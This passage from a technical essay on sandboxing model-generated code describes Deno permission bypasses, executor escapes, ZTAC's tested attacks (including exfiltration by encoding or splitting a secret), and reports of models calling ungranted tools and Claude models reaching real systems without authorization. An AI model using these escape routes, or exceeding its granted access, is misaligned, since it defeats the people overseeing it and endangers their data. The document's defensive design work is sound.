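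Deno has fixed that bug, but tty5.dev's *I’m not a fan of Deno’s security model* argues that patching such tricks one by one cannot work, because nobody knows every control code that every terminal accepts. For example, a program can change the terminal's colours to make the prompt hard to see. Deno's developers closed a report of this in 2026, arguing in part that AI agents tend to change terminal colours for legitimate reasons. tty5.dev seems right that the permission prompt should not share a screen with the untrusted program.

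Most agent hosts can avoid Deno's permission prompts. Deno doesn't show them when the program's output goes somewhere other than a terminal, and the `--no-prompt` flag disables them explicitly. If a person has to approve something, the host can ask in its own window.

A program can also give up permissions. In Deno's example, a program reads a configuration file when it starts and then calls `Deno.permissions.revoke` to drop its read access. The call only returns the permission to the state where Deno would prompt for it, so at a terminal the program can ask again. With `--no-prompt`, later reads fail.

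The call is useful in code the host has written. A module like `tools.ts` runs before the program that imports it, so it could read a file it needs and then drop the permission before the model's code starts. The call is no use as a restriction if the guest program has to make it, since the host can't count on the model to include it.

### Grants that contain other grants

`--allow-run=git` lets the guest program do anything it can get `git` to do, because `git` runs outside Deno with the user's normal access and Deno doesn't check its actions. AlHamdan and Staicu call the extra permissions that come with a grant *shadow permissions*. In Miller's terms, they are authority that the list of permissions doesn't show.

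Deno's documentation already warned that `--allow-run` and `--allow-ffi` bypass the sandbox. AlHamdan and Staicu found that broad file access also grants more than users are likely to expect. On Linux, some files expose information about the running system, so a program that can read them can learn environment variables and facts about the machine without `--allow-env` or `--allow-sys`. Write access to every file is worse because the program can alter a script that the system will later run outside Deno. They therefore regard `--allow-write` without path restrictions as a full bypass in most cases.

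CVE-2024-34346, a security flaw published in May 2024, involves special system files that can give a Deno program more access than its permission flags grant. According to the Deno project's advisory, GHSA-23rx-c3g5-hv9w, which is linked from *CVE-2024-34346 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), reading one such file can be equivalent to having `--allow-env`, and writing to another can be equivalent to having `--allow-all`. Since version 1.43, Deno has required `--allow-all` to open files in `/dev`, `/proc`, `/sys` or `/etc`, or certain special paths on Windows. For older versions, OSV's *JLSEC-2026-107* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, gives the workaround of setting explicit deny flags for those four directories, although symbolic links could defeat it.

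Hosts should not rely on that list for `/etc`. Deno's current permission reference gives `--allow-read=/etc` as an ordinary example and doesn't list `/etc` among the directories that need `--allow-all`. The fix also doesn't cover the user's home directory, which holds many startup scripts. A host that grants only the directory a program needs avoids both problems.

Narrow grants also have a weakness, because they rely on names, as Hardy's compiler did. Deno compares the name a program supplies with the names in the flag, but it doesn't determine what that name refers to. Deno checks the location of a symbolic link (a file system entry that points to another file or directory) and not of its target, so a link in an allowed directory can lead to a file elsewhere. The owner of a server name decides which machine it leads to, and AlHamdan and Staicu note that this could be one on the user's private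 network. A program name such as `uname` refers to whichever program of that name the system finds first.

A Deno flag isn't a capability in the strict sense, even though the error Deno throws when it denies permission is called `NotCapable`. In the invoice command, using the literal address 127.0.0.1:8700 avoids looking up a server name, but the program can still send any data to that port.

| Grant | What else it can convey | Documented remedy |
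|---|---|---|
| `--allow-run` (subprocesses) | Everything the user's account can do, because the new program runs outside Deno | List only specific, trusted programs, never `deno` or a shell, and trust the code as if it had `--allow-all` |
| `--allow-ffi` (native libraries) | Direct use of the operating system, past Deno's checks | Treat it as `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust the code |
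| `--allow-write` with `--allow-run` | The chance to replace a permitted program and then run the replacement | Give no write access to permitted programs or the directories that hold them |
| `--allow-run` with linker variables (settings starting `LD_` or `DYLD_`, which can load extra code into a new program) | Other code running inside a permitted program | Leave the variables unset; Deno now refuses them unless the run permission is unrestricted |
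| Access to a directory with existing symbolic links | Files outside the directory | Check the directory for links before granting it; Deno blocks links into sensitive system directories and requires full read and write access to create new ones |
| Read or write access to the whole file system | Environment variables, system information and, with write access, potentially everything | Use version 1.43 or later and grant specific paths; on older versions, deny the system directories |

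`--allow-run` is the hardest flag in this table to make safe. tty5.dev gives the example of a script that opens the user's text editor. Most editors are so configurable that a script able to start one can make it do almost anything. The post concludes that permission to run a single command is "mostly not a useful concept". There are exceptions, such as a server that accepts only `git` operations, where someone has designed both the command and its surroundings for the purpose. An agent host is better off wrapping the command in a registered tool that accepts a few fixed arguments.

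People also tend to grant more permissions than they need. AlHamdan and Staicu surveyed 5,400 packages on Deno's main registry and found that developers recommended broad permissions more often than narrow ones. They attributed this to how awkward it is to type long lists of flags for every run. Deno 2.5 later addressed this by letting a project store named permission sets in its `deno.json` file and select one with `-P`. A host could keep a set called `invoices` and review it once. The guest program must not be able to write to that file, or it could change its own permissions for the next run.

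### The permission broker and the audit log

Flags fix the grant when the program starts. Version 2.6 added an experimental *permission broker*, a separate process that decides each request as it arises. The host sets the variable `DENO_PERMISSION_BROKER_PATH` to a local connection point, and Deno sends every permission check there. If the invoice program tried to save its total to a file, the request and reply might look like this:

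```
{"v":1,"pid":10234,"id":1,"datetime":"2026-10-07T09:00:00.000Z","permission":"write","value":"./total.txt"}
{"id":1,"result":"deny","reason":"This run may not write files."}
```

The request contains the format version, the Deno process ID, an increasing request number, a timestamp, the permission and usually the specific resource. The reply repeats the request number and contains either "allow" or "deny", with an optional reason for a denial.

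When a broker is active, Deno ignores all allow, deny and ignore flags and shows no prompts. A host that adds a broker to the invoice command therefore loses the protection of `--allow-net=127.0.0.1:8700` unless the broker applies the same rule. A broker that allows every request is equivalent to `-A`.

Deno terminates the program immediately if it cannot reach the broker, if the connection closes, or if a message is malformed, out of order or has the wrong number. This prevents a program from gaining access by disrupting the broker, but a broker crash can stop the invoice program between reading the invoices and sending the email. Deno advises hosts to make sure the broker is resilient and audited before they turn it on.

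A request to the broker identifies the process but not the user or the task, so the host has to keep its own record of which guest program runs in which process. This works best with one program per process. If the broker allows a native library to load, it receives no information about what the library does afterwards.

Deno can also log permission checks. If the host sets `DENO_AUDIT_PERMISSIONS` to a file path, Deno adds a line to that file for each check with the format version, the time, the permission and the resource. Setting `DENO_TRACE_PERMISSIONS` as well adds the chain of function calls that led to the check. Deno can send the entries to OpenTelemetry instead of a file. OpenTelemetry is a common system for collecting records from running software.

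The log records both allowed and refused operations, but the fields Deno documents don't include the outcome, so the refused request for an exchange rate would look like a successful one. In the invoice example, the log would also show only that the program contacted port 8700, not which client's invoices it requested. The host has to record the client's identity when it handles the nested call.

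### Do the flags mislead people?

tty5.dev's main objection is that Deno tries to do the operating system's job. It filters calls to its own library, and the filter stops working as soon as other code runs, whether that is a subprocess or a native library. The underlying process still has all the user's power, so in the post's view it "only pretends" to be sandboxed. The post argues that this is worse than having no protection, because it may persuade people to run untrusted code without a real sandbox. It quotes a Deno developer's own assessment: "The main thing it protects you against is malicious code that isn't smart enough."

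MacWright, who spent most of four years at Val Town, replied in November 2026. Val Town runs JavaScript written by its users, and its previous sandbox, a library called vm2, had proved inadequate. The company then depended on Deno's flags, and in *I was a fan of Deno's security model*, MacWright (2026) reports no case in which they were to blame for a security problem. Val Town used `--no-prompt` from the first day, never granted `--allow-run` and gave users' code an artificial set of environment variables.

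This is one company's account of itself, and some breaches may have gone unnoticed. Still, a service open to strangers is a harder test than most software gets. The two sources also disagree less than their titles suggest. The tty5.dev post mainly concerns people who start a program at a terminal and then loosen its restrictions. It accepts that running code with no permissions, no prompts and separate limits on computing resources may be safe, but still advises against doing so. Those conditions are close to how Val Town worked, and to how a guest program with a narrow bridge would run.

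The charge of misleading people was fairer a few years ago. AlHamdan and Staicu quote earlier Deno documentation as promising that users could run untrusted code "with confidence". Deno's current *Security and permissions* page, dated June 2026, warns that untrusted code is "still scary" and recommends combining limited permissions, a worker, operating-system restrictions and a virtual machine or something similar. tty5.dev also recommends an operating-system sandbox, and *NodeShield* cites two research systems, NatiSand and Cage4Deno, that use Linux kernel features to confine native code and subprocesses.

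For model-generated code, Deno's advice is the right minimum. The flags make it easy to start a program with almost no permissions, and they produce clear errors when it tries something else. An outer layer limits the damage when Deno has a bug, and it can cap processor time and memory, which Deno's permission flags don't cover. An outer layer can't make up for a tool that is too broad. Deno made a similar point when it introduced Deno Sandbox, a hosted product for code written by language models. It argued that isolating the computation "isn't enough" because such code often needs real credentials and network access, so the platform also has to control where data goes.

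Anyone choosing Deno now also has to consider how long it will receive fixes. Cloudflare announced in October 2026 that it was acquiring Deno. The Deno team has promised monthly bug fixes and security updates for another year, after which it will stop developing the runtime (Willison, *Deno is joining Cloudflare*, 2026; Gooding, *Deno Goes the Way of the Dinosaur*, 2026). Deno's hosting service, Deno Deploy, will close after six months, according to Digital Matters' *Deno Joins Cloudflare* (2026). The code is open source, so others could maintain it, but a permission system inside a runtime needs continual repair. Lutra Security's records for June 2026 alone include two ways around Deno's file restrictions.

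Node has a similar permission model, which became stable in January 2025. As Willison notes, it can turn network access on or off but can't limit it to particular servers. The invoice command above would lose its most useful flag in Node, though the host could instead leave the network off and carry the nested calls over standard input and output.

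## Configuring the sandbox

A guest program can gain authority it should never have had if it breaks out of the executor or if the host grants it that authority. Deno's flags mix these two concerns, since one runtime both contains the program and controls which files and servers it can reach. Most other executors for model-generated code grant very little access by default and leave the rest to the host's configuration.

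A careless configuration can give a program too much access without the executor bug that a breakout needs. If the host stores the accounting system's password in a variable inside the sandbox, the invoice program can read it with one line of ordinary code. The program has minted nothing, so the no-minting argument still holds, but the host's grant is too large. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems from test machines that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

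### What holds the program in

The table compares five kinds of executor. The first four rows are based on the makers' documentation: Node.js's *VM (executing JavaScript)*, OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals*, Cloudflare's pages on Code Mode and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Executor | Absent by default | What enforces the boundary | What its makers claim |
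|---|---|---|---|
| `node:vm`, a Node module that runs code with its own global variables, in a worker thread | The host's local variables, and Node's functions for files and modules | Only the JavaScript engine's separation of one set of globals from another | Node.js: it "is not a security mechanism" |
| QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, compiled to WebAssembly | Files, network, other programs, environment variables, modules | The WebAssembly runtime | OpenClaw: "hardened guest isolation" |
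| A V8 isolate, a separate instance of the engine in the Chrome browser, as Cloudflare's Code Mode uses it | Node's functions, the host's credentials, network | The V8 engine and the platform around it | Varda and Pai: "unusually good at sandboxing" |
| An operating-system sandbox, as in Codex | Network, and writing outside the project folder | The operating system | OpenAI: it limits what the agent can touch |
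| A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel | Any disk or network connection that the host does not attach | The processor's virtualization features and a small monitoring program | Amazon, for its Firecracker microVMs: the isolation of a virtual machine at the speed of a container |

The Node.js documentation warns against running untrusted code in `node:vm` because the code stays inside the host's process, which has all the user's permissions. Running the code in a worker thread stops an endless loop from freezing the host but adds no protection against a breakout. OpenClaw still uses `node:vm` in a worker thread as its default executor. The project acknowledges that neither is a security boundary and directs users who need to isolate the program from the host to QuickJS.

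Earlier OpenClaw documentation listed QuickJS as the runtime and described the security posture as "model code is hostile". OpenClaw now describes the Node executor as "trusted host execution", while warning that prompt injection can influence the code. According to OpenClaw's *Code Mode configuration*, if a user has never changed the setting, Code Mode turns on automatically for any model that the catalog marks as good at writing Code Mode programs. The internals page still lists the feature as disabled by default. Some users may therefore run model-generated code in the Node executor without having chosen to.

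This default is defensible when an agent already has a tool for running shell commands with the user's full permissions, because a stronger JavaScript sandbox would then protect little. But the invoice program has only two narrow tools, so a weak executor would be the easiest way around its grant, and QuickJS is clearly the better choice.

WebAssembly is an instruction format that browsers and other hosts can run. WebAssembly code can use only its own block of memory and the functions that the host has connected to it. QuickJS therefore can't open a file unless the host supplies a function for opening files, and an attacker who finds a bug in QuickJS still has to escape the WebAssembly runtime. QuickJS is slower than V8, but this hardly matters for a program that spends most of its time waiting for tool calls.

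V8 isolates have separate memory but can share a process. Varda and Pai report that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes, so a host can create one for each program and discard it afterwards. They also praise its sandboxing, but as a vendor describing its own product. The Node version of TanStack's *Code Mode Isolate Drivers*, part of a set of open-source JavaScript libraries, creates isolates on the developer's own server, so the developer has to supply any outer layer of protection.

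Codex runs shell commands, which can start programs in any language, so it needs a boundary around whole processes. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, and on Linux it combines `bwrap`, which gives a process a restricted view of the machine, with seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. A microVM goes further by giving the program a separate kernel. It usually contains a complete Linux system, where the program can freely start processes and write files without doing harm, as long as the virtual machine holds nothing of value. A microVM is better suited to an agent that installs packages and builds software than to running a few lines of JavaScript.

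Settings can undo any of these boundaries. In Codex, turning on network access without the separate network proxy gives every command unrestricted outbound access, and a list of permitted domains has no effect until both are on. Docker, a common system for running software in containers, can block kernel features that the Linux sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and turn off Codex's own sandbox, but it warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside such a container, including Codex's credentials, without escaping it.

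### When the chosen executor is missing

An executor can fail to load, for example because an update broke a plugin. To keep the program running, a host might then switch to whatever executor was left. If OpenClaw switched from QuickJS to Node in this way, the invoice program would still produce the right total, and the bookkeeper would have no reason to notice that the isolation was gone.

OpenClaw *fails closed*, meaning that it stops the run when a protection is unavailable. Its stated policy is never to fall back silently to another executor or expose the full set of tools directly to the model. Deno also fails closed when it loses contact with its permission broker.

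This reduces reliability somewhat, but the failure is visible and somebody can fix it. Hosts should treat the rest of the configuration the same way. If the host can't read its policy file or start its network proxy, it shouldn't run the program.

### Cloudflare's Worker Loader, line by line

On Cloudflare's platform, a *Worker* is a small program that runs in a V8 isolate. The Worker Loader lets one Worker create another from code it has just received, and it takes the new Worker's whole grant as a single object. A configuration for the invoice program might look like this:

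```
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-01",
  mainModule: "invoice.js",
  modules: { "invoice.js": guestCode },
  env: {
    TOOLS: ctx.exports.InvoiceTools({ props: { client: "harlow" } })
  },
  globalOutbound: null,
  tails: [ctx.exports.RunLog({ props: { run: "204" } })]
});
```

`load` creates a new Worker every time, and Cloudflare's *API reference* recommends it for code written for a single use. The alternative, `get`, takes an identifier and may return an isolate already running under it. Cloudflare therefore tells developers to change the identifier whenever anything in the configuration changes. This matters for security because if the host narrows a guest program's grant but keeps the old identifier, the program may run in the old isolate with the old grant.

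**`compatibilityDate`** selects the version of the platform's behavior, and **`mainModule`** names the file to start with.

**`modules`** holds the program's code and any libraries the host supplies. It can also hold text, binary data and JSON. The guest can import anything in this list, so a settings file that contains a password doesn't belong here. The host assembles the list, which avoids the problem of Deno's unchecked imports.

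**`env`** is the set of values and references the program starts with. The program can read any plain string placed there, such as an access key. The example instead passes a *binding*, a reference to an object called `InvoiceTools` that stays in the host. The host fixes the client in `props`, and Cloudflare delivers that value to `InvoiceTools` with each call, so the program never has to name a client. Varda and Pai prefer bindings to filtering network traffic because a binding offers a fixed set of functions. With a filter, it is hard for the host to identify legitimate requests and for the model to predict which requests will fail. Bindings are clearer, as they argue, but a binding whose one function accepts any database query would still grant far too much access.

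**`globalOutbound`** controls the two functions that reach the network, `fetch()` and `connect()`. Setting it to `null` makes both fail. If the developer leaves it out, the new Worker inherits its parent's network access, which usually means the whole public internet. The invoice program could then send Harlow's invoices to any server, even though its tools can email only Harlow.

Cloudflare's Code Mode package sets `globalOutbound` to `null` unless the developer supplies another value, but the Worker Loader underneath it does not. A developer who starts with the package and later calls the loader directly can give the generated code network access by omitting one line, with no error and no change in the test results. The executor is equally sound in both cases, but a safer interface would require developers to set `globalOutbound` explicitly.

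The line can also name a proxy that receives every outbound request and can inspect, change, block or forward it. Cloudflare's sample gateway lists these options in a comment, but its code only forwards the request, so a developer who copies it without adding a check gets a proxy that blocks nothing. For the day's exchange rate, the host would do better to leave the network off and add a function to `InvoiceTools` that returns the rate.

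**`tails`** lists other Workers that receive the program's console output and errors when a request to it completes. The program can't switch this off, because the host configures it.

### Why the bridge should carry plain data

In JavaScript, almost every object has links to other objects, such as the object it inherits from and, through that, the function that creates objects of its kind. If the host passes one of its own objects to a guest in the same process, the guest can follow these links back into the host. It may then reach functions nobody meant to share, including ones that evaluate new code with the host's privileges.

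`node:vm` makes it easy to share objects between host and guest by accident, because the object that holds the guest's global variables is itself shared. In an example in the Node.js documentation, the host creates this object with `x` set to 2, the guest code adds 40 to `x`, and the host then reads 42 from the same object.

One response is to wrap every shared object in a *proxy*, an object that intercepts each attempt to use the original. The library vm2, which Val Town used before it moved to Deno, works this way. Its security disclaimer describes a "complex network" of proxies and advises developers to understand the library's limitations before using it. The library has to anticipate every path from one object to another, because code can escape the sandbox through a single missed path.

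Plain data is much easier to secure. The host converts a tool's result to JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, lists and records, and the guest's side builds new objects from the text. Those objects link only to the guest's own built-in functions. The host should also convert errors to text, since exceptions are objects too. OpenClaw allows only JSON-compatible values across its bridge, so it keeps a tool that returns images out of guest programs, and the model calls that tool directly.

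JSON protects only the intended route, the bridge. OpenClaw warns that its checks on tool calls won't contain a program that breaks out of `node:vm` some other way.

Cloudflare's bindings are live references, but they are consistent with the plain-data rule. The loader serializes `env` before passing it to the new Worker, so `TOOLS` arrives as a stand-in that can only send calls back. The real object stays in the host, where the Worker cannot follow its links. A bridge without this feature can get the same result by passing small numbers that refer to entries in a table in the host.

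### A rule on a name can protect the wrong file

Plain data has its own weakness, because much of it consists of names that still have to be resolved to actual resources, such as files. As with Deno's flags, a symbolic link in a permitted folder can lead to a file elsewhere, so a tool limited to the folder `harlow` could return another client's ledger.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many attacks on coding agents have this cause. A check approves a name, and a later step connects the name to a different object. Commey finds such gaps in five places:

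- A path can lead to an unexpected file.
- A permitted command can do something unexpected, depending on its options.
- A code repository can contain settings that make the version-control program git run other programs.
- A harmless-looking file can become a program when the developer's editor opens the folder.
- A person can approve a request, and the agent can then change what the request refers to.

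Codex keeps a project's `.git` folder read-only, and if `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, it protects that folder too. But as Commey points out, git accepts a folder of any name as a repository if it contains the right files, so a rule based on the name `.git` can't cover every repository.

Commey's remedy is a system for macOS called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). In its threat model, the attacker controls the model, all the code it writes and the agent software, may have planted files in the project, and knows the policy. Commey trusts the operating system's kernel, a host program called the *broker*, the person who wrote the policy and the person who reviews requests. Escapes from the kernel's sandbox are out of scope.

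The agent runs in a *cell*, a sandbox in which it can't read its own project files, use the network or start programs. It can only send signed requests to the broker. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker proceeds as follows:

1. It follows any links to find the actual file, and records the file's inode number, which identifies the file whatever its name is.
2. It applies the policy to the file's real location, ignoring differences between capital and small letters.
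3. It opens the file by walking through the folders one at a time, and fails if it meets a symbolic link, since someone must have put it there after the check.
4. It compares the inode number of the file it has opened with the one it recorded.

A file can also have several equally valid names, known as hard links. The broker can't tell what the other names are, so it asks a person for approval before reading such a file. The broker also generates a Seatbelt sandbox from the same rules for every program it starts, so a Python script can't read a file that the agent couldn't have requested directly. The sandbox is stricter than the broker because a script can't ask for approval, so any operation that would need it fails.

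Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, including re-creations of 10 incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Commey checked for the actual harm, such as a marked secret in a server's log, rather than relying on the broker's own report. Commey also ran 46 harmless operations and seven longer workflows in each configuration.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Harmless operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
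|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| A list of permitted tools, commands and servers | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The third row matters most for ordinary agents, because Commey modeled it on the sandboxes that vendors ship. That sandbox blocks network access and most writes by the commands an agent runs, but those commands can still read anything on the machine, and the agent process itself is unconfined. It therefore stopped only ten more attacks than the list did. All eight attacks that left a file for the developer's own tools to run later succeeded against it. In the fourth row, which had a broker but no cell, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker worked, so even a careful broker isn't enough by itself.

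The two attacks that beat the full system both sent a secret to a permitted server. One encoded the secret, and the other sent it in two halves. Checking names or objects can't prevent this, because the program had permission both to read the secret and to contact the server.

Commey also removed defenses one at a time. Without the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded. Without the path rules in the sandbox for programs, 7 more succeeded, and when the policy was applied to the requested name instead of the real file, 5 more did. The approval figure is a reason to treat the headline result with caution, because the 14 attacks held for review stay harmless only if the reviewer refuses them, and Commey didn't study how well reviewers do this.

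ZTAC's overhead is moderate. An empty request takes 4.0 milliseconds, nearly all of it to save a record that stops anyone from sending the same request twice. ZTAC adds 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the time it takes to start a program. The three workflows that failed needed a program to start other programs, a separate Python environment, or a form of git commit that ZTAC forbids. Many software builds need programs to start other programs, so ZTAC in its present form would frustrate a lot of developers.

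Commey designed both the defense and the attacks, tested them on one small Python project, and didn't run a real agent or any vendor's sandbox. The results are good evidence that the gaps exist and that the remedies close them, but weak evidence of how often ZTAC would fail against someone else's attacks. While building ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of them gaps between a name and the object it refers to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link. A script then pointed the link at a file of secrets, and the approval still worked. ZTAC now ties each approval to the file itself. Other developers have probably made the same mistake, since Commey made it seven times while looking for it.

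ZTAC, like Deno, matches server names as text, so a permitted name can still resolve to a private address. Codex's network proxy looks up the name first and blocks private addresses. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the name could resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens, and recommends controls at a lower layer if that is a concern.

The simplest remedy for guest programs is to accept fewer names from them. `harlow_unpaid` takes no arguments, so a guest program has no argument to misdirect it with. If a tool has to accept a path, the host should open the file first, check what it has opened, and read from that same open file.

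### Limits on time, memory and pending calls

A guest program can do damage without exceeding its grant by never stopping, filling the host's memory or sending thousands of calls at once. An executor therefore needs limits on resources as well as on access. These are the ones in OpenClaw:

| Limit | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each run or resumption | 10 seconds | 0.1 to 60 seconds |
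| Memory | 64 MiB | 1 MiB to 1 GiB |
| Output | 64 KiB | 1 KiB to 10 MiB |
| Nested calls in progress at once | 16 | 1 to 128 |
| Saved state of a paused QuickJS program | 10 MiB | 1 KiB to 256 MiB |
| How long a paused program survives | 15 minutes | 1 second to 24 hours |

TanStack is more generous with its Node isolates, at 128 MB and 30 seconds.

A program can last much longer in total than the 10-second time limit. The limit includes time spent waiting for tools, but not time spent waiting for a person to decide on an approval. If time runs out while tool calls are unfinished, OpenClaw can pause the program, and the model can resume it with a new time allowance. A program stuck in a loop that makes no calls fails when time runs out. The host has to enforce the limit from outside the guest's code, which OpenClaw's QuickJS worker does by interrupting the engine.

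The memory limit also depends on the executor. For Node, OpenClaw describes it as a best-effort limit that excludes some large blocks of data. None of the settings caps the memory of the whole host process, since tools also use memory on the host. An operator who needs a firm cap has to set one in the operating system or the container.

When a program makes more than 16 calls at once, the extra ones wait in a queue that holds up to 128. If it tries to queue more, that step fails and OpenClaw sends none of the step's new calls. This protects the accounting system from a sudden burst of calls. But the limit applies only to calls in progress. A loop that sends one email, waits for the reply and sends the next never has more than one call pending, so it could write to Harlow hundreds of times before the time limit. The invoice example prevents this by letting `email_harlow` work only once.

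## Registered tools as the program's capabilities

In a closed sandbox, what a program can do depends almost entirely on the tools the host registers. `harlow_unpaid` and `email_harlow` are capabilities in the full sense because the program can use them but can't create new ones.

### Building the catalog for one run

The bookkeeper's firm might have forty tools, covering payroll, banking and every client's mail. Before it runs a guest program, the host applies its policy to that list and puts only the tools that remain into the catalog for this run. On the host's side, the catalog for the invoice program could look like this:

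```
const catalog = new Map([
  ["harlow_unpaid", () => accounting.unpaidInvoices(harlow.id)],
  ["email_harlow", once((text) => mail.send(harlow.accountsEmail, text))]
]);
```

`once` is a helper that rejects a second call. Inside the guest, `tools.harlow_unpaid` is a *stub*, a short function that sends its name and arguments over the bridge and waits for the reply. The host looks up the name in the catalog and either runs the function it finds or returns an error.

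The lookup must search only this catalog. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) demonstrates the risk with claudette, a Python library for chatting with models. The model had one tool but called another function from the user's session, because the library didn't check the name against the list of granted tools. Jeremy Howard, quoted in the paper, calls that check "a clear and simple win". The example above uses a `Map` because a lookup in an ordinary JavaScript object also finds inherited names, such as `constructor`.

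Models sometimes call tools they don't have. Anthropic's *Tool reference* tells developers to return an error if Claude calls a tool they have disabled. It also warns that tools in different sets can share a name, such as `screenshot`, so the host has to look up each tool by both its set and its name.

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, `allowed_tools=["Read", "Grep"]` approves those two tools automatically but doesn't remove the others. A call to an unlisted tool goes on to the next permission check, so a developer who mistakes the setting for a complete catalog of tools may grant more than intended.

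The catalog should also stay the same while a program runs, so the host can work out the program's permissions once, in advance. OpenAI doesn't let a running program search for more tools, so the model has to load any it needs beforehand. Anthropic has the application resend the tool list with every result it returns to a paused program, and the new list applies for the rest of the turn. Anthropic tells developers to send the same list each time. A host that rebuilds the list carelessly could change the program's grant partway through a run.

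### Searching for tools

Describing hundreds of tools to a model takes up a lot of its input, so most systems let it look them up. Cloudflare's Code Mode first gives the model only the names of the connected services. A program can then call `codemode.search()`, which returns a ranked list of functions, and `codemode.describe()`, which returns a *type declaration*, a statement of what a function accepts and returns.

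Neither of these grants a capability. If the model reads a declaration for `list_payroll` but the catalog has no such entry, calling it fails. OpenClaw follows the same rule. Its search covers only the tools that policy already allows, and a call to a tool it finds goes through the same policy and approval checks as any other call.

Carey's *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens* describes a server that gives agents access to Cloudflare's services through two tools, both of which run code that the model writes. Code run through `search` receives a description of the services as plain data, while code run through `execute` receives an object that can send requests to them. A program run through `search` can therefore find out how to change a firewall rule but cannot change one.

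*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for agents that alter themselves, builds on this distinction between the actions a model can see and the actions it may perform. Zhang also tested whether showing fewer tools affects the work. Loading descriptions on demand and showing them all from the start each produced 13 fully correct runs out of 15. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a developer can decide what to display based on cost and rely on the catalog for security.

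A tool's description can still be sensitive, since a name like `harlow_bankruptcy_file` suggests that Harlow is involved in a bankruptcy. Agent libOS therefore looks up a remote tool's hidden details only after checking that the process may use the tool.

### Connectors and credentials

Most useful tools connect to a service that requires a login. A *connector* is the host's code that links such a service to the guest program. Cloudflare's connectors can wrap custom code, a machine-readable description of a web service, or a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. A connector named `github` appears in the guest as an object with functions such as `github.list_pull_requests()`.

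The access token stays on the host's side, like the accounting system's credentials in the invoice example, and so does the connector's *client object*, the software that talks to GitHub. Giving the program the client object could expose the token, because such objects often store it in a property that any code holding the object can read.

Connectors are so easy to add that a host can grant too much without noticing. Varda and Pai describe how Cloudflare's software fetches an MCP server's list of tools and turns all of them into functions the program can call. The server's author, who knows nothing about the task, therefore determines what the program is granted. To grant less, a host has to pick functions from that list or write its own. It should also give the connector a token that permits only what those functions need, in case the connector has a bug.

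### `allowed_callers` at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a field, `allowed_callers`, that lets a developer state whether the model may call a tool directly, from a program, or either way. The companies differ in how binding they say the field is.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Field left out | The model can call the tool directly | Claude is guided to call the tool directly |
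| Programs only | `["programmatic"]`: only code in a program can call the tool | `["code_execution_20260120"]`: Claude "is guided" to call the tool only from code |
| Both | The model can use either route | Claude may use either route |
| Tools from MCP servers | Programs can call them, and an approval rule can pause the program | Programs can't call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector |
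| Other notable cases | Programs can call shell and code-interpreter tools | Programs can't call the computer-use and browser-use toolsets |

"Guided" is a weak word for an access rule, and Anthropic's reference is inconsistent about it. A table describes the field as restricting which callers can use a tool, but the explanation below the table describes it as guiding Claude. The API rejects a request in which the developer tries to force a direct call to a program-only tool. That check applies to the developer's request, but a host also needs to know what happens if Claude ignores the guidance.

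A host should therefore treat Anthropic's field as an instruction to the model, not as a security boundary. If a tool must never run from inside a program, the application has to refuse such calls itself, using the record of the caller that comes with each call.

OpenAI's wording is firmer, but OpenAI also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call in their own application, "even when it comes from a hosted program". This is good advice however strictly a company enforces the field, because `allowed_callers` limits only where a call can come from. A program that may call `list_invoices` can still request the wrong client's invoices, which makes the host a confused deputy if it returns them.

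Anthropic's `strict` setting guarantees that a tool's inputs match their declared format, but it isn't available for tools that programs can call. A guest program may therefore send text where the tool expects a number, and the application has to check for such errors.

### Bindings or network filters

A host can let a program use an outside service through bindings, or it can let the program send network requests and filter them. On most platforms, a program needs general network access and a key to reach a private service, so the host has to filter its traffic and the program could leak the key. Varda and Pai prefer bindings partly because the host then has no traffic to filter and the program has no key to leak.

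Filtering is difficult in the invoice example because a request for Harlow's invoices and a request for another client's might differ by one number in a long web address. A filter that checks only the server's name would allow both.

But bindings work only for programs written to use them. `git` and `npm`, which downloads JavaScript packages, send ordinary web requests and don't use bindings. In April 2026, Cloudflare added features for customers who run such software in containers and announced them in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*.

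The container sends a request to GitHub without a token. An *outbound Worker*, a handler running outside the container, receives the request, attaches the token and forwards it. The handler can choose a different token for each container. Encryption would normally stop the handler from reading or changing web traffic, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each container and makes the container trust it. The handler can then decrypt each request and encrypt it again.

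The host can also list the permitted servers, and the platform then blocks all others. The host can change the rules while the container is running. In Cloudflare's example, the host permits GitHub and npm while the container installs its packages, then blocks all web requests.

With these features, a filtered program no longer has to hold a key, which removes that objection. Bindings still have the advantage of a clear boundary. Cloudflare's GitHub handler attaches the token to every request for that server, so the container can do anything on GitHub that the token allows. A handler is ordinary code and could check each request in detail, but the developer would then have to list the permitted operations, which is most of the work of making a binding.

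Bindings are the better choice for a short program that a model has just written, because the model can write its code to use whatever functions are available. A filter that injects credentials is probably the best available option for a container full of existing software. Many hosts will need both bindings and a filter.

### One tool can outweigh forty

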